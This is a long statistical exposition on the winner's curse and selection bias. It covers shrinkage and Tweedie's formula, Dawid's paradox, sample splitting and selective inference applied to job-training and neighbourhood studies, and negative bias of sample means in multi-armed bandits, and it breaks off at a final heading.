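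*SumVg* uses the formula to estimate how much of the variation in a trait all the measured variants explain together. Each variant's contribution depends on the square of its effect, and squaring the posterior mean gives too small a value on average. Suppose that the true effects and the errors are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared true effects then average 1, the squared raw estimates average 2, and the squared posterior means average only ½. Adding the posterior variance, also ½, to each squared posterior mean brings the average to the correct value of 1.

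### Dawid's paradox

In 1994 Philip Dawid pointed out that selection does not change a Bayesian posterior. In his example, an analyst tests several crop varieties and estimates the true yield of the one with the highest average. Because the posterior already conditions on all the data, it is the same whether the analyst chose that variety beforehand or picked it because it came top. Many statisticians find this hard to accept because they have learned to adjust for having picked a winner.

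Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, uses a simulation to show why it is nevertheless correct. Each run has ten treatments whose true values have variance 1 and whose errors have variance 4, so λ is 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one treatment at random, and in another 500 the one with the highest estimate. The winners had higher estimates, but among treatments with the same estimate, the average true value was the same in both groups. When Senn fitted a line through each group, the slopes were 0.19 and 0.20. The winner gets a larger correction than a typical treatment, but only because its estimate is higher.

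According to Senn, anyone who can write down the prior already knows the whole population of treatments, so the other nine in the trial, a small random sample from that population, add no information. Efron gives the same answer for gene 610. Anyone who holds a prior under which a z-value of 5.29 has a posterior mean of 4.11 is in effect claiming to have seen infinitely many past genes with that z-value, whose true effects averaged 4.11. The selection of gene 610 from 6,033 genes cannot outweigh that evidence.

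Hardly anyone has such knowledge. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, estimates that checking a normal prior empirically would require the true effects of dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of drugs. Even a prior with a very large variance, which implies little about any one drug, specifies the exact distribution of effects across all drugs.

To bring the other treatments back in, Senn adds a level to the model. The treatments in a trial belong to one class, such as a family of similar chemical compounds, whose mean is unknown. The total variance of the true values stays at 1, and a share γ² of it lies within the class. Suppose that the error variance is ½, the highest estimate is 3 and the others average 1. Without the extra level the posterior mean of the winner is 2. With it, Senn's formula gives these values:

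| Share of variance within the class, γ² | 2 treatments | 5 treatments | 100 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If compounds in a class are all alike, the high estimate is mostly luck, and more treatments make this clearer. If they differ a lot, the other estimates can raise the winner's posterior mean, because their average of 1 is above the prior mean of 0, which is evidence that the class is good. The number of treatments now affects the winner's posterior mean, but being the highest still does not, because any compound with an estimate of 3 alongside others that average 1 would get the same result.

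A single trial doesn't show how much classes differ from one another, so the analyst has to supply part of the model from outside the trial. James–Stein estimation avoids this by estimating the group mean from the data alone. Hayashi (2025) finds that the results of hierarchical models depend strongly on the choice of prior and of the prior for its parameters. For large data sets, Hayashi proposes a hierarchical model that replaces the second prior with Efron's correction.

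A Bayesian has to allow explicitly for one kind of selection. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, notes that the argument for ignoring selection works for separate treatments but not for repeated samples of the same one. Suppose a breeder grows a single variety on ten plots and reports only the best yield. With an error variance of 4, a variety whose true value is 0 has a best yield of 3.1 on average. A reader who mistakes this for a single measurement and multiplies it by 0.2 estimates the true value at 0.6, although the report is no evidence that the variety is better than average.

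### Few estimates, or dependent ones

The more parallel estimates there are, the more precisely a prior can be learned from them. With k estimates and a normal prior, the standard error of the noise share in the James–Stein formula is √(2/(k − 5)) times its true value. This is 63 percent for 10 options, 39 percent for 18 and 2 percent for 6,033. The noise share of 0.79 for the 18 baseball players therefore has a standard error of about 0.3, so half of the early differences between them could have been real.

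Even so, having to estimate the prior adds little error. The total expected squared error is kλσ² if the prior is known, and James–Stein adds 3(1 − λ)σ², which does not grow with k. For 18 players with λ = 0.21, the total is about a third of the error of the raw averages, close to what Efron and Morris found. With four options, James–Stein reduces the error of the raw averages by at most a quarter. Tweedie's formula needs far more data because it requires the slope of f in the tail, not just one variance.

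Errors shared by the options cause too much shrinkage, because they don't add to the spread around the group mean. If s = σ = 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the spread around the mean has a variance of 1.5, of which only 0.5 is noise, so the correct weight is two thirds. The James–Stein formula subtracts the full error variance of 1 and gives one third.

The reverse mistake is to set σ too low. Efron's second example compares two types of leukemia using 7,128 genes from 72 patients. If most genes do not differ, the centre of the histogram should have a standard deviation of 1, but it was 1.68. Taken at face value, this would mean about 2,500 genes differ between the two types. Efron thinks unmeasured differences between the patients, such as age or sex, could easily have widened the histogram. If all the extra width is error, σ² is 2.8, and applying Tweedie's formula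 with σ = 1 makes only about a third of the necessary correction.

### Precision and true values

When estimates differ in precision, their z-values alone don't contain enough information to correct them. Suppose true effects have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 and an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 2 both have a z-value of 4. Shrinking the estimates themselves gives a posterior mean of 1.6 in both cases. Applying Tweedie's formula to the z-values instead gives both the same corrected z-value, which makes the second effect four times as large as the first. *False discovery rates* therefore recommends keeping two numbers for every test, the estimate and its standard error.

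This still assumes that precision and true value are unrelated. In baseball they are related, because managers let good hitters bat more often. Suppose players with only 45 at-bats have a mean true average of 0.240, while the mean for all players is 0.260. A method that gives their early averages a weight of 0.2 and the overall mean a weight of 0.8 will overrate them by 0.016 on average. Shrinking each player towards others with a similar number of at-bats removes this error, but each prior must then be estimated from fewer players.

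### A winner unlike the rest

Efron and Morris included Clemente in the sample because he was known as an unusually good hitter. A method that treats him as one of 18 similar players has to underestimate his average. In 1,000 simulated seasons with 90 at-bats per player, using averages from the rest of 1970 as the true averages, every James–Stein estimate for Clemente was below his true 0.346. The typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.049 for his raw average. James–Stein did better for 14 of the 18 players and worse for the two best and the two worst.

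The obvious remedy is to choose a better comparison group, a choice that *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) discusses under the name "relevance". The data do not always show which group is better. Efron describes a study that compared brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without at 15,443 locations. He used a test designed to keep false positives to a tenth of all findings. When he ran it on each half of the brain separately, it picked out 281 locations in the front half and none in the back. When he ran it on the whole brain, it picked out 198. The division into front and back was arbitrary, and most of the 281 locations lay in a single band where all the z-values were high.

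In 1972, Efron and Morris proposed a simpler safeguard, moving no estimate more than one standard error from its raw value. In the simulated seasons, this reduced Clemente's typical error from 0.077 to 0.056 and the total squared error for all 18 players from 0.0235 to 0.0196. But the limit also applies to players who were merely lucky, so when the group has no exceptional player like Clemente, part of the winner's overestimate remains.

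## Reporting the effect of a chosen treatment: sample splitting and selective inference

Empirical Bayes needs many parallel estimates, but a clinical trial or a website test may compare only ten treatments. If all ten are equally good, the winner's raw estimate is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average. A researcher without a prior can still get an unbiased estimate of the winner's effect by using only data that had no influence on the choice.

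### Splitting the data

In sample splitting, the researcher picks the winning treatment using half the patients on each treatment, then estimates its effect from the other half. The errors in the second half are independent of the choice, so they average zero whichever treatment won, and the expected disappointment is zero.

The estimate now uses half as many patients, which raises its standard error from 1 to 1.41. With ten equally good treatments, splitting is still worthwhile because the raw estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.65, most of it bias. With only two, the raw estimate's typical error is 1, so splitting increases the error.

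Splitting also leads to worse choices unless the treatments are equally good. Suppose the true effects of the ten treatments have a standard deviation of 1, equal to the standard error of an estimate from the full data. The table shows the expected true effect of the chosen treatment relative to that of the average treatment.

| Share of data used to choose | True effect of the choice | Standard error of its estimate |
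|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 2.24 |
| 100% | 1.09 | no fresh data left |

Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two results. This recovers some precision, but less than the usual formula implies, because that formula treats the two results as independent. Suppose two treatments are equally good. If the same one wins in both halves, both estimates tend to be high. If a different one wins in each half, each treatment's estimate comes from the half in which it lost, so both tend to be low. The standard error of the average is therefore about 15 percent larger than the formula gives, and a nominal 95 percent interval based on the formula covers the truth about 92 percent of the time. Berman and colleagues found such undercoverage in small simulated trials.

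### Too low for the best treatment

A split estimate is unbiased for the treatment that the first half picked, but on average it is too low for the best treatment. The proof that van Hasselt gives is short. If w(i) is the chance that the first half picks treatment i, then

E[split estimate] = Σ w(i)μ(i) ≤ max μ,

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The two sides are equal only if the first half never picks an inferior treatment. Disappointment is zero, so the maximization bias is minus the regret from choosing with half the data. For two treatments one full-data standard error apart, the split estimate is 0.31 too low, while the raw estimate is only 0.20 too high. At two standard errors, the figures are 0.32 and 0.05.

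Cross-validation divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn to estimate the value of the option chosen with the rest. It has the same downward bias. In van Hasselt's simulations of website advertisements, the best method depended heavily on the problem. With 1,000 ads that all had a true click rate of 50 percent and 100 visitors each, the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high, while cross-validation was unbiased. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate of the best ad's true rate when there were 30 ads with true rates from 2 to 5 percent and 10,000 visitors each, but the least accurate when there were 3,000 such ads with 100 visitors each.

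Van Hasselt also tried cross-validation in reverse, choosing an ad using one visitor per ad and estimating its click rate from all the other visitors. One visitor is almost no evidence about an ad, so the method in effect reports a typical click rate. Its error stayed at about 1.3 points as the number of ads rose from 30 to 3,000, but it went from the least accurate method to nearly the most accurate because the other methods got worse.

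The downward bias may also affect the error rates researchers report for classifiers. Varma and Simon (2006), whose figures van Hasselt quotes, tuned a support vector machine (a program that learns to classify examples) on an artificial problem where its true error was 50 percent. The lowest estimated error among the settings they tried was 41.7 percent. Nested cross-validation, which keeps the final test cases apart from those used to choose the setting, gave 54.2 percent.

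Varma and Simon attributed the excess to training sets that were one case short, while van Hasselt attributes it to the general bias of cross-validation. An error of 50 percent suggests that the data contained nothing to learn. If so, every setting would be equally good, and by van Hasselt's theorem cross-validation would have no bias to explain the excess. Varma and Simon's explanation could still hold. If the two classes are the same size, removing one case leaves its class in the minority, and a classifier with no other information will tend to put that case in the other class.

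### Fresh data for the winner

A plain split leaves the winner's first-half result out of the final estimate. Cohen and Sackrowitz's two-stage estimator recovers part of that information. Stage one measures every treatment, and stage two measures only the winner again. Let X and Y be the winner's estimates from stages one and two, and let r be the runner-up's estimate from stage one, each with a standard error of 1. Y alone is unbiased. The average Z = (X + Y)/2 is more precise but biased upward, because X had to exceed r to win.

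Suppose we know only Z and r. Without selection, X would follow a normal curve around Z with standard deviation 1/√2. Since the treatment won, X must have exceeded r, so only the part of the curve above r remains. Each possible X implies that Y = 2Z − X, and the average of these values of Y is

Z − φ(B)/(√2·Φ(B)), where B = √2(Z − r).

This is the two-stage estimator. Averaging Y over all the cases with the same Z and r does not change its expectation and can only reduce its variance. The result is conditionally unbiased, meaning it is right on average whichever treatment won. If X is 2.0, r is 1.9 and Y is 1.0, the estimate is 0.66. If r is −1 instead, the treatment did not need luck to win, so the estimate is 1.50, the plain average of the two measurements.

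The same formula works for a trial split into equal halves. It makes the estimate more precise, but researchers still choose the treatment using only half the data.

### Conditioning on the win

With a single round of data, no unbiased estimator of the chosen treatment's true effect exists, but *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) derives a median-unbiased one by conditioning on that treatment having won.

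Take independent estimates with standard errors of 1. Given the runner-up's estimate r, the winner's estimate V follows a normal curve around its true effect μ, cut off at r. For any v above r,

P(V > v, given the win) = Φ(μ − v)/Φ(μ − r).

With v set to the observed estimate, the median-unbiased estimate is the μ that makes this probability ½. The values of μ that make it 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95 percent interval.

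Suppose the winner scored 2.0 and the runner-up 1.9, each with a standard error of 1. If the winner's true value were 2, it would beat a rival at 1.9 by more than 0.7 half the time, and by 0.1 or less only 7 percent of the time. Such a small margin is typical only if the winning estimate came from far out in the tail, where the normal curve falls very steeply. The probability of a margin of 0.1 or less reaches ½ when the winner's true value is −4.8. A treatment that bad would have to be overestimated by 6.7 standard errors to win, which practically never happens, but the calculation takes the win as given. The 95 percent interval for the true value runs from −35 to 3. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that such intervals have infinite expected length.

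### The hybrid method

A much simpler interval, which Andrews and colleagues call a projection interval, is valid no matter how the researcher picks the winner. It replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate with a larger number, chosen so that the intervals for all the treatments contain their true effects at once with 95 percent probability. That number is about 2.24 for two independent treatments, 2.8 for ten and 3.28 for fifty. But the interval stays just as wide when the winner is far ahead and its estimate hardly needs correcting.

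Their hybrid method starts with a projection interval that contains the true effect 99.5 percent of the time. For two treatments, this interval is the estimate plus or minus 3.02. The method then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming that the true effect lies inside the interval. This also cuts off the winner's curve above, at μ + 3.02, so the corrected estimate can never fall more than 3.02 below the raw one. Because the assumption fails at most 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of an overestimate is within 0.25 percentage points of 50 percent.

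The next table applies each method to a winner at 2.0.

| Method | Estimate, runner-up at 1.9 | 95% interval | Estimate, runner-up at 0 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.00 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 2.00 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| Projection | 2.00 | −0.24 to 4.24 | 2.00 | −0.24 to 4.24 |
| Conditional | −4.84 | −34.9 to 3.05 | 1.97 | −0.37 to 3.96 |
| Hybrid | −0.88 | −1.02 to 3.12 | 1.97 | −0.35 to 3.98 |

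Even the hybrid estimate of −0.88 is a drastic correction, because when two options are equally good, the higher estimate is only 0.56 too high on average. The hybrid interval is more useful here than the point estimate.

The hybrid method also gives up part of the conditional guarantee. A conditional interval is right 95 percent of the time among the trials that one particular treatment wins, but a hybrid interval has that accuracy only over all trials together. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless the result matters only when certain treatments win, for example because nobody could put the others into practice.

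### Job training and neighbourhoods

JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts, ran at 13 sites from 1985 to 1988. Only one site, the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, had a large estimated effect. Participants there earned $6,547 more than the control group in the third and fourth years, and the next-best site's estimate was $2,093. The Department of Labor then tested the CET model at 12 other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group.

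Andrews and colleagues tested whether the winner's curse could explain the reversal by simulating the 13 sites with their differences scaled down to allow for noise. The winning site's raw estimate was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Splitting the sample would have removed this bias but lowered the true effect at the chosen site by an average of $514, or about a quarter.

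In the actual data, however, CET was three standard errors ahead of the next site, and the hybrid method lowers CET's estimate by only $2. The forecast interval for the 12 new sites runs from $2,531 to $10,529, far above the result observed there. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme did work less well elsewhere, perhaps because CET had close ties with employers in San Jose. They had to reconstruct the standard errors from published significance levels, but their conclusion would hold unless the true errors were at least 1.72 times as large.

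Shrinkage gives a very different figure for CET, about $3,000, using a normal prior fitted to the 13 estimates, with a mean of about $780 and a standard deviation of about $1,160. The hybrid method corrects for CET having the highest estimate, but not for how rare an effect of $6,500 is among such programmes. The result at the 12 new sites is still about 2.5 standard errors below what the shrunken estimate predicts. At the four sites that copied CET most faithfully, the shortfall is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the winner's curse might explain much of it. But 13 sites are too few to determine a prior well, and CET also succeeded in a separate trial with single mothers, so $3,000 may be too low.

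The corrections made more difference in a study of neighbourhoods. For each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, Andrews and colleagues picked the top third of census tracts by how much children from poor families later earned. They compared these tracts with those where families with housing vouchers lived. The average advantage was 12.25 percentile points of adult income in the raw estimates and 10.27 in the hybrid estimates. Hybrid intervals were about three times as wide as conventional ones but excluded zero in all 50 zones. Conditional intervals were more than 16 times as wide and included zero in 22 zones, because there are so many ways to pick a third of the tracts that near-ties are unavoidable.

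In simulations based on the same data, empirical Bayes with a normal prior usually had the smallest typical error of any method. But its intervals contained the true value from less than 1 percent to just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the zone. Empirical Bayes may therefore be preferable for a single estimate, and the hybrid for a reliable interval.

### Splitting without the raw data

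Researchers can no longer split the JOBSTART sample because its individual records are inaccessible, but data thinning, also called data fission, needs only the estimates and their standard errors. For each estimate V, the researcher draws an artificial error W from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard error. The researcher then chooses the treatment with the highest V + W and estimates its effect from V − W. The covariance of V + W and V − W is the variance of V minus the variance of W, which is zero. If the variables are normal, V + W and V − W are therefore independent, so V − W is an unbiased estimate of the chosen treatment's effect.

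Each number has a standard error of 1.41, the same as after an even split. Using V + γW and V − W/γ instead, with γ below 1, improves the choice but makes the estimate noisier. Thinning has the same drawbacks as splitting. It also requires normal errors of known size, and its result depends on one random draw that another researcher would not reproduce.

### Intervals that adapt to the lead

Other recent work tries to narrow the simultaneous interval when the winner is far ahead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) criticizes several earlier intervals for requiring independent observations and for staying equally wide however obvious the winner is. The hybrid interval narrows as the winner becomes clearer, but it never quite shrinks to the uncorrected interval because it uses part of its 5 percent error allowance for the initial projection interval. With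 a clear winner it is only slightly wider, with a half-width of at most 2.0025 standard errors instead of 1.96.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple way to see when conditioning helps. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. To declare the best of ten treatments effective at the 10 percent level, a standard simultaneous test requires its p-value to be below 0.01. The conditional test requires it to be below a tenth of the next-smallest p-value. If the two smallest p-values are 0.02 and 0.5, the best treatment passes only the conditional test. If they are 0.001 and 0.002, it passes only the simultaneous test, even though the evidence for both treatments is strong. Conditioning can therefore do better only when some of the other treatments are harmful, since harmful treatments tend to have p-values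 close to 1.

### Which correction for which purpose

Berman and colleagues tested nine procedures in simulated trials with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They scored each procedure on seven measures: regret, plus bias, mean squared error and interval coverage for both the selected treatment and the best treatment. The table gives their recommendations for most of these measures, with the gap between treatments expressed in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

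| Target | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, selected treatment | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Raw estimate |
| Bias, best treatment | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Raw estimate |
| Interval coverage | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Raw interval |
| Regret | No difference | Raw estimate | Raw estimate |

The recommendations about bias follow from the link between disappointment and regret. When the treatments' true effects are equal, cross-fitting is unbiased for both the selected treatment and the best one, but when the effects differ, it is too low on average for the best one. For mean squared error, the bootstrap or shrinkage does well when the true effects are nearly equal, and the raw estimate does well when they are far apart.

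A company that tests new designs against a well-tuned current one may mainly want to know whether the winner beats it. Correcting for bias can then do harm, because the correction adds variance and may leave the company unable to tell. An agency that will adopt the winner of a one-off study needs an accurate forecast for that policy, so it should care more about the bias.

The gaps in the table apply only to trials of about that size. With 100 participants, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is one standard error of the difference between the treatments. With 10,000 it is ten standard errors, so no correction is needed. Berman and colleagues also simulated tests modelled on Optimizely, a commercial platform for website experiments. These tests had 5,700 visitors and two to ten variants, and 82 percent of the variants had no effect. Even with that many visitors, the gaps were small compared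 with the noise. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few variants, and ranking by the raw estimates had the lowest regret throughout.

Berman and colleagues propose intervals based on empirical likelihood, which tests each candidate value by how much the observed data would have to be reweighted to fit it. The method first checks whether the treatments are close enough to count as tied and, if so, uses a different cutoff. Its intervals had close to the intended coverage in all of their simulations, but the proof assumes that the gap between treatments stays fixed as the sample grows. Andrews and colleagues warn against corrections without a guarantee that holds for all gaps at once, since more data does not remove the problem of near-ties. Their hybrid method has such a guarantee, but Berman and colleagues found it too cautious in some simulations, and its intervals contained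 the true effect too rarely in small trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

### When separate models share an error

All these corrections assume that each treatment's own estimate is unbiased, or nearly so. This is true of the average outcome in a randomized trial, but often not of the predictions of a model that recommends different treatments for different people.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024. Each paper fitted a model to past data, used it to find better decisions and reported the improvement. All but two used a model's predictions to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the decisions. Four trained a separate model on separate data for the evaluation. Even this method, which resembles sample splitting,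 can show large gains that don't exist.

Suppose that the benefit of a drug rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 10 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to doses spread evenly over the range, predicts a benefit of 9.95 at a dose of 1. The model's typical error over the whole range is only about 0.6, but choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing a dose of 1, where the drug does nothing. A second model of the same form, trained on other patients, will produce the same line and so appear to confirm the benefit of 9.95.

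A model of the right form can fail too. Suppose refugees can go to city A or city B, and their job prospects rise with a score x at a rate b in both cities. If almost everyone in the data went to B, we can't tell from the data whether the score matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that penalizes large coefficients, then attributes half of b to the score in general and half to the score in B. For someone with x = −1, it correctly predicts −b in B, but it predicts −b/2 in A. Its predictions therefore favor A for everyone with a negative score and imply an average gain of 0.2b, although the city makes no difference. A second model with the same penalty would have the same error.

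A second sample exposes random errors, which differ between samples, but errors that come from a model's form or its penalty recur. A search for the decision the model rates highest will find cases where these recurring errors make a decision look better than it is. Such cases tend to be rare and to have little effect on the model's overall accuracy.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. Two studies, by Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021), had predicted that better matching would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. In the simulation, employment depended on the refugee and on the location but not on the match between them, so no assignment that filled every location could beat any other. Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. They found a false gain of about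 60 percent with boosted decision trees, the type of model Bansak and colleagues had used, and smaller false gains with two other types.

Evaluating the same assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the training data reduced the false gain from boosted trees but left it large. It didn't help for a penalized regression, and it removed most of the false gain for random forests, though not in every set-up. Resampled data overlap with the original, so the simulation does not test evaluation on a fully separate sample. The evidence that separate samples can fail comes from the two constructed examples, which prove that failure is possible but don't show how often it happens.

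Inverse probability weighting avoids the problem by using only observed outcomes. It counts the refugees whose actual location happened to match the recommended one, and weights each by one over the probability of that assignment. If those probabilities are known and the test data are separate, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. But it is very noisy because few refugees match, only about 23 of 1,000 if there are 43 equally common locations. A refinement uses the model's predictions for everyone and corrects them with the errors observed in the matching cases. This keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the noise if the model is good.

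The simulation shows that the published method produces estimates of gains where there are none. It does not show that the published assignments fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams before releasing it, and Bansak and colleagues responded in 2026 with estimates of the gains that do not rely on a model's predictions.

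## Bandit algorithms and sample means that are too low

In most of the cases so far, each option got a fixed amount of data, and only the final choice depended on the results. But a website testing ten headlines will often show the ones that are doing well more frequently, so early results determine how much data each headline gets. This tends to make the average for any given headline too low, whereas an estimate selected for being the highest tends to be too high.

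The standard model of such a process is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. There are several options, called arms, each with its own true value. In every round an algorithm pulls one arm, receives a noisy reward and learns nothing about the arms it didn't pull. Its regret is the total reward it loses over all rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. Four algorithms come up repeatedly:

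- Greedy pulls the arm with the highest average so far.
- ε-greedy does the same, except that in a small fraction ε of rounds it pulls an arm at random.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each average, larger for arms with fewer pulls, and pull the arm with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best.

### Three pulls

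Suppose two arms both have a true value of 0, and their rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1. An algorithm pulls each arm once, getting X1 and X2, and then pulls the arm with the higher reward again.

If arm 1 trails, its average stays at X1. If it leads, it gets a second reward Y, and its average becomes (X1 + Y)/2. Y is zero on average whatever came before, so the second pull removes half of X1, on average, whenever arm 1 leads. X1 itself averages zero over all runs, which leaves

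bias = −½ · E[X1; X1 > X2],

where the expectation counts runs in which arm 1 trails as zero. The higher of the two first rewards averages 0.56, and it belongs to arm 1 half the time. The expectation is therefore 0.28, and the bias is −0.14. Arm 2 has the same bias.

In the runs where arm 1 leads, a second pull halves the overestimate in its average, leaving it 0.28 too high. In the runs where it trails, its average stays 0.56 too low because the arm gets no further pulls.

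The individual rewards are not biased. If many people ran this experiment and pooled all their rewards from arm 1, the pooled average would be zero, because each lucky run contributes two rewards and each unlucky run only one. The bias appears when every run's average counts equally, however many pulls it contains. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula:

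bias = −Cov(average, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls].

An arm's average is too low if a higher average tends to go with more pulls.

### When the bias is negative

Xu and colleagues had argued informally in 2013, while estimating revenue from search advertisements, that bandit averages are too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved it under two conditions:

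- *Exploit*: if an algorithm would pull an arm, it would still pull it if the arm had a higher average from the same number of pulls and nothing else had changed.
- *Independence of irrelevant options*: when the algorithm doesn't pull an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which other arm it pulls.

An arm's expected average is then at most its true value, for any number of rounds fixed in advance. The two are equal only if the arm's results don't affect how often the algorithm pulls it. The rewards don't have to be normally distributed. With two arms, the Exploit condition alone is enough. All four algorithms above meet both conditions, at least when Thompson sampling uses the usual priors.

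The best arm does not always have the smallest bias. Nie and colleagues work out the three-pull case for arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates μ₁ and μ₂ and ties going to arm 1. The biases are −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for arm 1 and −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for arm 2. If both rates are 0.9, these come to −0.041 and −0.005. (Nie and colleagues write that arm 2 is the more biased when both rates are close to 1, but their formulas give the reverse.)

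They also simulated five arms with true values from 0.25 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59 percent of runs with ε-greedy, 66 percent with greedy, 67 percent with Thompson sampling and 74 percent with lil' UCB, a variant of UCB. Without bias, the figure would be 50 percent. In a simulation with three arms, the best arm's bias soon disappeared under lil' UCB because the algorithm kept pulling that arm. The bias persisted under greedy, which can abandon the best arm for good after a bad start.

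In long experiments, the bias of a poor arm can be largest when the gap to the best arm is small but not zero. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, found this with three arms and 100,000 rounds of Thompson sampling. When the gap was large, the algorithm dropped the worst arm so early that most of its data came from the opening rounds, before results had much influence on sampling. When there was no gap, the algorithm sampled the arm heavily in many runs, which made its average nearly right. When the gap was small, the algorithm typically sampled the arm for a while and then dropped it after a run of bad luck.

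### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Nie and colleagues' theorem covers an arm and a finishing time fixed in advance. In practice, people often stop when the results look clear and then report the best arm. Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners for this reason, and they separate three ways in which results can influence an estimate:

- *Adaptive sampling* gives an arm more pulls when its rewards are higher. By itself, this makes the average too low.
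- *Adaptive stopping* ends the experiment sooner when an arm's rewards are higher. By itself, this makes the average too high. If you toss a fair coin until the first head and then report the share of heads, your report will average 0.69 instead of 0.5.
- *Adaptive choosing* reports an arm because its rewards were high. By itself, this also makes the average too high, and it is the optimizer's curse.

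When the three are combined, the bias can be positive or negative. In the three-pull case, suppose we report whichever arm has the higher average at the end. The early leader keeps its lead five times out of six. The reported average is 0.35 too high, although each arm's own average is 0.14 too low, because the arm we report differs from run to run. With one pull per arm, the reported average would have been 0.56 too high, so the extra pull of the leader removes more than a third of the overestimate.

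To find the sign of the bias in general, Shin and colleagues use a quantity that is zero if the arm is not reported and one divided by its number of pulls if it is. The reported average is too high if raising any single reward from the arm can only increase this quantity, and too low if it can only decrease it. They prove that lil' UCB always meets the condition for overestimation when it is used to find the best arm. It stops once one arm has many times more pulls than all the others together, and reports that arm. A higher reward from that arm leads to fewer pulls of the others, so the algorithm stops sooner and collects less new data to offset a lucky reward. Whether other algorithms for finding the best arm also overestimate its mean was an open question in 2019.

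A follow-up by Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that an arm's bias can change sign when we consider only the runs that meet some condition. In the three-pull case, for example, arm 1's sample mean is on average 0.14 too low over all runs but 0.28 too high in the runs where it led.

### Weighting the rewards

Inverse-probability weighting, which also works for the refugee assignments, removes the negative bias if the algorithm chooses arms at random with known probabilities. We divide each reward from an arm by e, the probability of pulling that arm in that round, then add up the results and divide by the total number of rounds, T. In each round, the arm contributes its reward divided by e if it is pulled, which happens with probability e, and zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore its true value, whatever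 happened in earlier rounds. Unlike the number of pulls, T is fixed, so it can't be correlated with the rewards.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple experiment on two equally good arms. In the first half, each arm is equally likely to be pulled. In the second half, the arm that led in the first half gets 90 percent of the pulls. The trailing arm then has a 10 percent chance of being pulled, so its later rewards get a weight of 10, and a few of them dominate its estimate.

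Their remedy is to give less weight to rounds in which the arm was unlikely to be pulled. The simplest version divides each reward by √e instead of e, then divides the sum by the total of √e over all rounds. The next table gives the results for one arm in this design when T is large, assuming a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are in units of 1/√T.

| Estimate | Bias | Typical error |
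|---|---|---|
| Average of first half only | 0 | 2.00 |
| Plain average | −0.27 | 1.54 |
| Divided by e | 0 | 1.94 |
| Divided by √e | −0.15 | 1.62 |

Dividing by e is barely more accurate than throwing away the second half of the data. The plain average has the smallest typical error despite its bias. Dividing by √e leaves more than half of the bias, but it gives valid confidence intervals. The estimate's standard error is larger in runs where the arm trailed, and the error divided by this standard error follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

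If the arm's true value isn't zero, dividing by e or √e adds noise. An "augmented" version avoids this by first subtracting a running estimate of that value. Hadad and colleagues use this version and also propose weights that reduce the variance further when an arm is rarely pulled. In their simulations, confidence intervals based on the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal, while the new intervals contained it about as often as they should.

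These weights work only if the probability of pulling each arm falls slowly, so the algorithm must pull poor arms more often than the lowest-regret algorithms do. The weights don't work for greedy or UCB, which give every arm but one a probability of zero in each round. Confidence sequences, which are intervals valid at all rounds simultaneously, work with any algorithm and any stopping rule, but they are often much wider than necessary and require something like a known limit on the size of the rewards.

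### Conditioning, and fresh data

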